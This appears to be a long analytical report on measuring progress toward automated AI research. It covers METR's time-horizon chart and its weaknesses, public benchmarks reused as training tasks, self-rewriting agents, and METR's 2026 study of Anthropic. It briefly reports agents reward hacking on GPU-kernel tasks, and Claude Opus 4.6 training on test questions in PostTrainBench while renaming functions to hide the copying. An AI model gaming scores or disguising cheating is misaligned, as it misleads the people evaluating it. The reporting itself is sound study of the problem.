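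By January 2026, the newest models were passing most of the tasks. METR increased the suite to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and it revised another 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software that it used to run the tests, although this had little effect. It then estimated the horizons of 14 models again, including these:

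| Model | Horizon with 170 tasks | Horizon with 228 tasks | 95% interval with 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

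On METR's new task suite, the same older models looked weaker than before and the same newer ones looked stronger. The estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the tasks had changed. METR acknowledged that the trend was "somewhat sensitive to task composition" but thought the new suite was better overall. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months.

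The larger suite was adequate for only a few months. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. METR had already said in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needed to build harder tasks, because most of those used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

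METR published its next version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and some that require more judgement. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the strongest models can finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, they would have reached about 68 hours by November, well over a working week. Either the 12-hour estimate was too high or the new tasks give shorter horizons for the same models, so the two sets of results should not be joined into one trend line.

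Models did worse where nobody could check the answer automatically. They failed to design evaluations that METR's staff could use and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. They are improving, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to calculate a reliable trend, and its researcher Matt Putz expects calculating one to remain difficult. This seriously limits predictions of automated AI research, because a researcher has to choose which problems are worth working on before there is anything to check.

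### Tidy tasks and real work

Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, objected that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that it timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR partly agrees. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. Time horizons can also differ greatly for other kinds of work. For using a computer by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

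METR's main reply is that the trend holds even if the exact horizons don't carry over to ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. This is a good reply if the question is how quickly AI is improving. It is less helpful for predicting when a developer will reach the threshold, because that also depends on how well its models do messy research.

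In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models did less well on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, a writer and investor, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the size of this difference. He found that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Faisal gives the real-work horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam estimated the METR figures from a separate index of AI ability, so part of the difference may come from that conversion.

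Another part of the difference probably arises because METR times skilled contractors who have never seen the project before. On some real changes to METR's own software, contractors took five to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's 16 minutes is the time an employee would need, an outsider might need between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. This would explain much, but not all, of the 33-fold difference. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's job.

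The speed of progress may not carry over either. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have tried to improve. It saw no similar speed-up in a test where models had no access to outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

### Guessed human times

METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in its January 2026 suite and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of all 228 tasks, the times came from an expert's judgement because METR had no usable measurements. Human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates, according to Faisal.

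The main obstacle is cost. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR would have to spend this money again whenever models outgrew the tasks. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that the time a task takes humans probably can't fully explain how hard it is for AI, and suggests also recording what it costs people and AI together to complete it.

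*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the guesses matter by recalculating the results with uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, because a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, since the times from successful attempts understate the difficulty of a task that many people fail.

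METR's defence of the trend looks fairly strong, because if every guess is wrong by the same proportion, the line on the chart moves up or down but keeps its slope. The slope would change if the errors were proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would cause such an error, and asked METR for the data to check.

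### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026. They estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 models without relying on it.

Analysis of METR's task suite found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold and both models would move up the chart by the same distance.

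METR's researchers had already tried more flexible curves, but they fitted a separate curve to each model, and the predictions were no better than the simple formula's. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one shared curve to all the models, and it predicted the results of tasks they had left out more accurately. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new methods gave almost the same results.

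Nguyen and Fithian accept that horizons have grown exponentially. They also found that the line on METR's chart almost exactly matches a more general measure of ability calculated from the same results without converting them into human time. The chart is therefore a reasonable summary of how good models are at METR's tasks, even where the number of minutes is misleading.

This finding matters more for comparing developers. If one company's horizon is twice another's, the difference in ability depends on where the two horizons are on the scale. Nobody has measured how difficulty rises for tasks longer than about 30 hours, and there could be another flat stretch there. Anyone who converts a difference in horizons into months of lead is assuming that difficulty keeps rising steadily in that range.

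### Too few long tasks to rank rivals

METR has very little evidence for ranking the models near the top of its chart, although the chart looks like a league table because each point has a model's name on it. Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice as long as any task in the suite. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the two ends are about 13 months of progress apart.

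The logistic formula helps explain why the interval is so wide. With an average β, a model with a 12-hour horizon has a 59% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and a model with a 24-hour horizon has a 72% chance. If all 31 long tasks took eight hours, the model with the longer horizon would pass only about four more. A few lucky runs, or a few tasks that happened to suit one developer's model, could make that model's horizon look twice as long as a rival's.

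Comparisons between two models should be somewhat more reliable than their separate intervals suggest, because both models attempt the same tasks and any error in the human times affects both. Even so, METR has warned against reading much into a difference of 10% or 20%. Larger differences are meaningful. For example, the January interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ends at 106 minutes and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 starts at 170, so the chart clearly separates these two models, which were released nine months apart. The intervals for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 overlap for most of their length, so the chart cannot separate those two.

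METR's results can also arrive late or not at all. METR added Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026, more than two months after Google released it. At one point it had no results for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR says it has limited capacity and that nobody should treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its calculations that had affected earlier results.

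A follower can therefore use the chart to see that it is far behind, which it probably knows already, but not to tell whether it has nearly caught up. This makes the chart a poor guide for decisions in a close race, such as whether a leader can pause for three months without losing its lead. The chart could also mislead both sides. For example, a leader whose score was low by chance might believe it had lost its lead and cut back on safety work to regain it.

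### The tasks METR keeps private

METR has published only a few of its HCAST tasks and keeps most of them private to reduce the chance that a developer trains on them, by accident or on purpose. When it tests an open-weight model on another company's server, it chooses a company that keeps none of the data. METR has published the seven RE-Bench tasks, its method, its analysis code and its results for each task.

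Developers therefore can't train directly on most of the test, as they can with MLE-bench, but they can train on similar tasks. The LessWrong user shash42 argued in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that developers can learn from METR's published descriptions which kinds of task to train on. Some ranges of task length also contain so few tasks that a small, well-chosen improvement could noticeably raise a model's horizon.

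METR has suggested that agents do better on another programming benchmark, MirrorCode, either because its tasks have precise, checkable specifications or "because AI companies are already training on similar tasks". *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes this suggestion. Its analysis of METR's data found little support for any simple explanation of which tasks agents do best, but the data and method were limited.

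When METR keeps tasks private, a follower that wants to train for them must pay specialists to write similar tasks and scoring programs. The chart still gives followers a goal, but it probably does less than a fully public benchmark to help them catch up, because it gives them less to train on.

### Who uses the chart

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* said in February 2026 that on some days the whole technology world seemed to be waiting for METR's next update. The *New York Times* compared METR's chart with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

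Developers also pay attention to the chart. OpenAI compared its models' performance on employees' tasks with their performance on METR's, which would make little sense unless its readers already knew METR's results. But neither the comparison nor Wang's remark shows that a company changed its research plans because of the chart, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind were trying to build better coding agents anyway.

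There is some evidence that METR's time-horizon chart has influenced business decisions. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star, reports that chief executives have radically changed their strategies because AI might eventually replace whole departments. It also notes that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can do. If these companies buy more AI services as a result, all the leading developers gain customers, and the one with the best product probably gains most.

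The evidence about investors is weaker. Nguyen and Fithian presume that the chart has convinced many people that AI will bring good returns, but they name no fund or company that invested because of it. Naam, an investor, thinks forecasts based on the chart are badly wrong. Such a well-known chart has probably had some effect on funding, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of AI products.

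People who want to slow AI down use the same chart. Nguyen and Fithian write that it helped prompt calls for a slowdown from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders, before the idea became front-page news in the summer of 2026. They also cite the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who compares the chart with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that drew attention to climate change. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explanatory article, describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which summarises for governments the evidence on AI's abilities and risks.

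METR's time-horizon chart has reached politicians, and at least one has used it to argue for restrictions. This is close to what Christiano and other supporters of public testing hoped for in 2023. The chart has also reached people who want to invest in AI or build it faster. Nobody has measured which group it has influenced more.

### Why METR publishes its results

Kwa and colleagues give several reasons for measuring time horizons. Many developers have promised to base their precautions on what their models can do, so they need good measurements. Most benchmarks saturate too quickly to follow progress for long, and they use different scales, so nobody can easily compare GPT-2 with a recent model. A measure in hours is also easier to understand than a percentage on an unfamiliar test, and it lets people forecast when AI might be able to do a month's work.

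METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. It prioritizes measurements that help assess the risks of AI acting on its own, but sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity.

For most of these purposes, METR would not need to name the models. A forecaster needs to know how quickly the longest horizon is growing, and a politician needs to know roughly what AI can do. METR could give each developer its own score privately for use in its safety decisions. In 2023, a commenter similarly suggested publishing only the best performance on each task. An anonymous chart would still attract attention and investment to AI, but it would give companies less to compete over.

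If METR published its results without naming the models, outsiders could no longer check whether a company's claims about a particular model agreed with those results, or notice that METR had not tested an important model. Readers could also often guess which model was which, because METR plots each one by its release date.

The names may matter less as the tests become less precise. METR acknowledges in the title of its November update that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". It has begun to look for more direct evidence of AI speeding up research, including inside Anthropic. This evidence could give a better warning than a time horizon, but developers are much less willing to let rivals see it.

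## Tests turned into training tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. MLE-bench is public, and in 2026 several groups trained AI systems on tasks that imitate MLE-bench or newer public tests. Such training is the most direct way a published test can raise the ability it measures. The groups included universities as well as Meta and ByteDance, which compete with the leading developers.

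### From a score to a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, but nobody has to explain the right method. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares a group of attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to act the same way again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

A Meta project called SandMLE used this algorithm with Kaggle-style tasks. An attempt earns up to 0.1 for laying out its reasoning correctly, 0.3 for a valid set of predictions and 0.1 for beating the median competitor. Reaching the bronze and silver standards adds 0.2 each, and gold adds the last 0.1. Four invented attempts at one task might score as follows:

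| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashes | 0.1 | −1.50 |
| Valid predictions, below the median | 0.4 | −0.12 |
| Better than the median | 0.5 | +0.35 |
| Bronze standard | 0.7 | +1.27 |

If all four programs had crashed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing, so partial credit matters a great deal. When Meta's team rewarded only correct layout and gold medals, its largest model later won medals in 13.6% of test competitions, compared with 27.3% with partial credit. The gradually rising scores that Open Philanthropy asked for in 2023 also make better rewards.

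Choosing a research question is much harder to reward. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars for each. The agents did all the engineering without help. But the papers' original authors graded the results like conference submissions, gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats and carried on.

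Each of those grades came from an expert who had spent months on the question. SandMLE needs 64 grades for a single adjustment to the model (four attempts at each of 16 tasks), and no group of experts could grade that fast. AI reviewers might eventually do the grading. In the same study, they found many of the problems that the human experts later raised. But a model in training could learn to get higher grades from an AI reviewer without doing better research.

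*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that AI research systems succeeded most clearly where an automatic check decided which results counted, as in formal mathematical proof. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) similarly concludes that self-improvement depends less on the subject than on how someone can verify the results.

### Small copies of Kaggle competitions

Even with an automatic score, machine learning tasks are slow to train on because each attempt involves training other models. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, traced most of the delay to the size of the datasets. The MLE-bench competitions they started from averaged about four million examples each, and a typical program took 196 seconds to run. An agent could take up to 20 steps per attempt, so one adjustment to the agent could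 require 1,280 programs, which would take almost three days to run one after another.

SandMLE replaces the competitions with invented ones that have only 50 to 200 examples. Programs then take 14 seconds on average, so the same 1,280 programs would finish in about five hours. Meta's team could not delete most of the original data instead, because the human scores that define the medals would no longer apply.

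Language models build each new task in four steps. The first model takes the structure of a real competition and applies it to another subject. In one case, a competition to identify animals in photographs became a task to classify road damage in 147 blurred images. The second model writes a program that generates the data according to a hidden rule, and runs several simple solutions to set the medal standards. The third writes the scoring program, and the fourth writes the instructions. This process turned 60 MLE-bench competitions into 912 working tasks, and the team used 848 of them for training.

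The team trained three versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and tested them on the 22 easiest MLE-bench competitions, which were not among the 60. For comparison, it also trained each version to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions to the original 60.

| Model | Medals before training | After imitating Claude | After SandMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
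| Qwen3-14B | 4 of 22 | 4 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 of 22 | 5 of 22 | 6 of 22 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model, won seven. The paper describes the improvement over imitation as 20% to 67%, which is a difference of only one or two competitions in each case. The results are encouraging for a first attempt, but there are too few to show how large the benefit is.

Some of the improvement carried over to scaffolds that the models had not trained with. With one, AIRA, Qwen3-14B went from two medals to five and Qwen3-30B from four to six. With another, AIDE, Qwen3-14B gained one medal and Qwen3-30B gained none. The team also tried 62 other Kaggle tasks from MLE-Dojo, which scores an agent by the share of human competitors it would have beaten. Qwen3-30B rose from 29 to 39 out of 100 with MLE-Dojo's own scaffold, but only from 26 to 29 with AIDE.

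The models improved partly because they learned to finish the task. Qwen3-30B produced valid predictions in 68% of the test competitions before training and in all of them afterwards. This cannot fully explain the improvement, because Qwen3-14B with AIRA already produced valid predictions every time before training and still won three more medals afterwards.

SandMLE is good evidence that a published test can be used directly as a source of training material. Every training task started from material in MLE-bench, which was also the final test. Meta's team described the method in detail, including the instructions it gave the four models, so another developer could copy it.

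Other projects had already enlarged the supply of tasks. MLE-Dojo (2025) offers Kaggle competitions as interactive environments, where an agent can try something, see the result and try again. MLE-Smith (2025) uses a team of agents to produce new machine learning tasks automatically. MLGym (2025) is both a benchmark and a framework for building research agents, and its own agent repeatedly revises its latest attempt. These projects give developers more variety, but SandMLE's speed makes large-scale reinforcement learning practical.

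### An agent rewritten by its scores

A developer can also use test scores to improve an agent without training its model. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, did this in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They started with a simplified version of AIDE and had another agent repeatedly rewrite its code.

The rewriting agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, read the code and scores of earlier versions and proposed a new one. The new version worked on tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent design. It ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash and had a fixed budget, so it could not score higher just by spending more. The system kept a rewrite only if it raised the average score on data that the new version could not see.

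The system tried 99 rewrites in eight days and kept seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. But picking the best of 99 noisy results overstates the improvement, so the team also ran four outside tests that it had not used in the selection.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (algorithms) | MLE-bench (22 competitions) | FML-bench (research code) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) |
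|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Rewrite 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Rewrite 85 (final) | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Weco's production agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final version was clearly better than the initial one. Its lead over the production agent was convincing on ALE-Bench, small on MLE-bench and negligible on FML-bench. The WeatherBench 2 result comes from a single task with three runs per agent, although the rewritten versions found nearly the same strong solution every time.

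*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of the four to ordinary AI research. Its 18 tasks, from fields such as privacy and fairness, require agents to improve existing research code. In a comparison of six agents, the most complex one scored 0.193, barely above the 0.192 of a simple agent that kept any change that helped. One of FML-bench's makers also worked on Weco's study.

Many of the changes in Weco's final version were practical. The original sent its whole history to the model at every step. The final version sent a short summary instead, making its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. It also switched between five strategies, trying a different one on its best solution every five steps. Human engineers work on the same problems, so this automated work that developers already pay for.

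Reward hacking became less common even though the agents were selected by score. Weco tested the agents on writing faster programs for graphics chips. It counted reward hacking when most of a program's apparent speed gain disappeared in real use, or the program crashed there. The rate fell from 55% for the starting version to 32% for the final one. The final version also repaired a scoring script that had been failing on all of a task's test cases whenever one of them failed.

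The results do not show that self-improvement speeds up. Weco put rewrite 47 in charge of further rewriting and compared it with the production agent in the same role. Over three runs each, they averaged 0.780 and 0.782. The team called the test inconclusive and said that a better one would be too expensive. It would be much stronger evidence of a developer nearing the threshold if an agent improved its successors faster than people could.

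Both models in the experiment came from leading developers and were available to paying customers. A follower could therefore use the same method without a strong model of its own. The leaders could also use it with better, unreleased models.

### Predicting which experiments will work

An agent can usually propose more experiments than it can run. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tried to save computing time by predicting which ideas were worth testing. Most of the team works at Meta.

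At each step, the agent writes 15 possible changes to its program. A research preference model compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. The simpler version of the preference model reads the plans, the code and the results so far. Another version uses more compute because it first runs small pilot experiments. Both use an existing language model with no extra training.

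The team tested the idea on AIRS-Bench, a benchmark of 20 tasks from recent machine learning papers. Several of AIRS-Bench's makers also worked on the preference models. An agent has 24 hours with one GPU to get as close as it can to the best published result, with no starting code. The score uses the following formula, in which *s* is the agent's result:

φ(*s*) = −log₁₀ |*s* − best possible result|

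normalised score = (φ(*s*) − φ(worst agent)) / (φ(published record) − φ(worst agent))

If the worst agent is right 50% of the time, the record is 95% and a new agent reaches 90%, the new agent's normalised score is 0.70. Each halving of the remaining error adds the same amount to the score, so the last few percentage points of accuracy raise it a lot. An agent that beats the record scores more than 1.

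| How the agent chose its next experiment | Average score on AIRS-Bench |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Preference model, reading only | 0.711 |
| Preference model with pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Running all 15 and keeping the best | 0.748 |

Running all 15 would take far too many resources to be practical, but it shows how much a perfect choice at each step could achieve. The version with pilot experiments closed 70% of the gap between random and perfect choices. Both versions reached the original agent's 24-hour score in about 15 hours, and together they set new records on two tasks.

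This saving would be especially useful to a developer with few chips. Having a model guess which program will score best also automates a small part of research judgement, which is otherwise hard to reward. But someone else had already chosen the question, the dataset and the measure of success.

Meta developed the preference models partly with records from 40 unreleased AIRS-Bench tasks, twice as many as it had made public. Like OpenAI with PaperBench, Meta had material that outsiders lacked.

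### Tests of AI building AI

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training, the further training that a language model needs before it is a useful assistant, because at first it has only learned to predict text. Every AI developer has to do this work. An agent gets one of four small models, one of seven target benchmarks, and ten hours with a single GPU. It has to find its own data and write its own training code. Most of the research team works at institutes in Tübingen, Germany.

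When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2. The untrained models scored 7.5, and the versions their developers had trained for general use scored 51.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9. Later official results include 32.0 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and 33.8 for Claude Opus 4.8.

The early gains are less impressive than they look because the untrained models scored 18.1 when they were just shown a few worked examples. Many of their mistakes had come from answering in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by fixing such problems, but thought approaching 50 would require more advanced methods. Agents have already beaten the official versions on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small Google model to score 89% at using software tools, compared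 with 67% for Google's own version, which also had to be good at many other things.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions. An AI judge flagged 12 of the 84 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer. In one of them, it had renamed functions, which disguised the copied questions. The benchmark gives such runs the untrained model's score, but if a developer used a similar task as a reward, any cheating it missed would train the model to cheat.

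Another of the new tests, RSI-Exam, comes from the RSI-Exam Team and sets research tasks that a computer can run and score. *RecurSciBench* (2026) describes it as a test of iterative research and algorithm improvement. Zhou and colleagues, who made Singularity-Bench, rate it as only partly realistic and say it covers only part of AI development.

Singularity-Bench, on which Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score of 1.25, goes further by requiring agents to build training systems as well as use them. In one task, the agent has 12 hours to write a reinforcement learning system and use it to train a coding model. The model trains on 655 tasks, and the testers then try it on programming problems the agent has never seen. The agents have no internet access, which makes cheating harder.

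Most of the human-made systems that Opus 5.5 matched or beat are open-source software running on four GPUs. The result shows that an agent can replace good public tools on a small scale, but not how it compares with the private systems a leading developer uses on many thousands of chips. The best open-weight agent, based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, trailed the three proprietary agents but was the cheapest of all 11 agents, at $4.36.

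A few researchers are trying to depend less on fixed targets. *RSI-Env* (2026) includes a setting where agents work toward an open-ended goal without seeing benchmark results. This setting is closer to real research and gives developers less to train on.

### From PostTrainBench to RSI-Dojo in eight months

PostTrainBench soon became a target for developers. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) compared its new method with three earlier agents designed for automated post-training. In the same month, researchers from ByteDance and three universities released RSI-Dojo, a set of 281 training environments in the style of PostTrainBench.

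In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built the environments automatically. Their software searched an existing evaluation platform and three years of papers from seven leading conferences, and picked out 547 possible tasks. It then discarded those that would not run, gave unstable scores or failed to separate strong models from weak ones.

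The team had stronger models attempt the tasks and kept 324 work sessions that avoided common mistakes and produced a better model. It then trained two smaller Qwen models to imitate these sessions, without using reinforcement learning.

| Model | PostTrainBench score in the team's tests |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.7 |
| The same model after RSI-Dojo | 16.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 13.1 |
| The same model after RSI-Dojo | 30.0 |
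| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 |

A fairly small open model thus overtook GPT-5.5 on this test. This is the clearest example so far of public work helping a weaker model catch up in one part of AI research. Gao and colleagues released their data, so other developers who are behind can do the same.

The gain was narrow, though. The trained model's score of 30 is about what Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach by fixing simple problems, and many of its early improvements came from correcting the output format. On a shorter version of the benchmark, it earned no points for trying to improve small models at competition mathematics. The stronger models had rarely succeeded at such tasks, so it had little to imitate. Nearly all the environments also resemble PostTrainBench, so the result is weak evidence that the model got better at AI research in general.

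The follower also had help from PostTrainBench's website, which shows what earlier agents did, including which datasets they used. Gao and colleagues downloaded these datasets in advance and made them available to every model they tested. A public benchmark can therefore spread the best entrants' methods as well as the tasks.

Automated training does not always work. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), an agent running on Kimi K2.6 tried to make the same model better at programming. It made seven attempts in about 12 hours and spent an estimated $739, but every version it tested did worse than the original. Raising a weak model to the level of others is easier than improving one that is already good.

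### What the makers say about acceleration

Rank and colleagues hope PostTrainBench will help people track the automation of AI research and study its risks, and they plan to release harder versions as agents improve. They warn that even partial automation could speed up AI development in some areas, and they want strong oversight in place before agents can handle post-training in general. Their warning, like those in OpenAI's papers on MLE-bench and PaperBench, is about capable agents and doesn't address what developers might do with the benchmark.

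People who build training tasks mostly treat acceleration as the purpose of their work. Meta's SandMLE team describes its method as a scalable way to train better engineering agents. Weco presents self-improvement as an answer to the rising cost of research. Gao and colleagues plan to test whether their trained models can train better successors.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), a different team at Meta, are more cautious. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, they argue that AI systems that do research with people are probably safer than systems that improve themselves alone. They also acknowledge that benchmarks both reveal what models cannot do and supply "new targets to hill-climb on". Christiano and Cotra weighed this problem in 2023, when the danger was that engineers might optimize models for a test. By 2026, a published test could become hundreds of training tasks with hardly any human work.

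### Do followers gain most?

All the detailed evidence about training on these tests comes from published research, mostly with small open models. Meta and ByteDance took part in this research, so at least two large companies that trail the leading developers have studied how to turn public tests into training tasks. Their papers don't show that either company used the method for its main products.

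Much less is known about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. OpenAI also tests its models on a short version of PostTrainBench. This shows that the company wants its models to be good at post-training, but not which tasks it trains them on. METR suspects that AI companies train on tasks similar to some programming benchmarks, which they could do without using the benchmarks themselves.

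Leading developers probably have better material for training tasks than anything public. *RSI-Forge* (2026) and RSI-Dojo turn published papers into automatically scored tasks. A leading developer could do the same with its own unpublished experiments, which are more recent, closer to its real work and invisible to competitors. OpenAI already uses bugs from its own research as a test. Another public benchmark would add very little for a company with thousands of such records.

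Public tasks should still save a follower more time, but the automatic methods also make benchmarks less necessary as a source of tasks. RSI-Dojo's 281 environments came from papers and an evaluation platform. PostTrainBench provided the format and the final test, but ByteDance's researchers would have had the papers without it.

Good benchmarks are harder to produce automatically. Li and colleagues asked an agent to write benchmarks with different amounts of human help. Claude Opus 5 scored 98% on the one the agent wrote alone, which made it useless for measuring progress, and 66% on one the agent wrote with detailed human instructions. As long as this difference lasts, followers will benefit from benchmarks that others have designed carefully, though leaders can use them too.

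Computing power limits what a follower can do with free tasks. A full run of PostTrainBench costs up to about $840 for GPUs, plus $600 to $750 for a model like Claude Opus 4.6. Most companies could easily afford that. Meta's researchers needed 200 GPUs for 24 hours to fully evaluate their preference models on AIRS-Bench. Reinforcement learning on a leading developer's largest models would cost far more.

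RSI-Dojo's approach needs fewer chips, because the small model learns from a few hundred good examples. But the follower depends on stronger models to produce those examples, and it can use a leader's model only after the leader makes it available. The follower can therefore catch up with models already on the market while the leader does its research with a better one.

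## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

A leading developer's internal records show how its unreleased models perform, which methods are working and how much of the research AI now does. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying such records at Anthropic. Anthropic removed large parts of METR's report before publication and said it did so to avoid helping competitors. Its choice of what to remove is unusually direct evidence of what a developer thinks would help a rival.

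### Eleven weeks inside the company

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It also saw measurements from pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

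METR's access was limited. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked nor was invited to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It is hard to say which result Anthropic would have preferred. In an Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) note that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome faster progress. But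 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

### How METR arrived at a factor of 1.9

METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

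Anthropic has recently progressed by about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (dprkay, 2026). A 1.9-fold speed-up therefore implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

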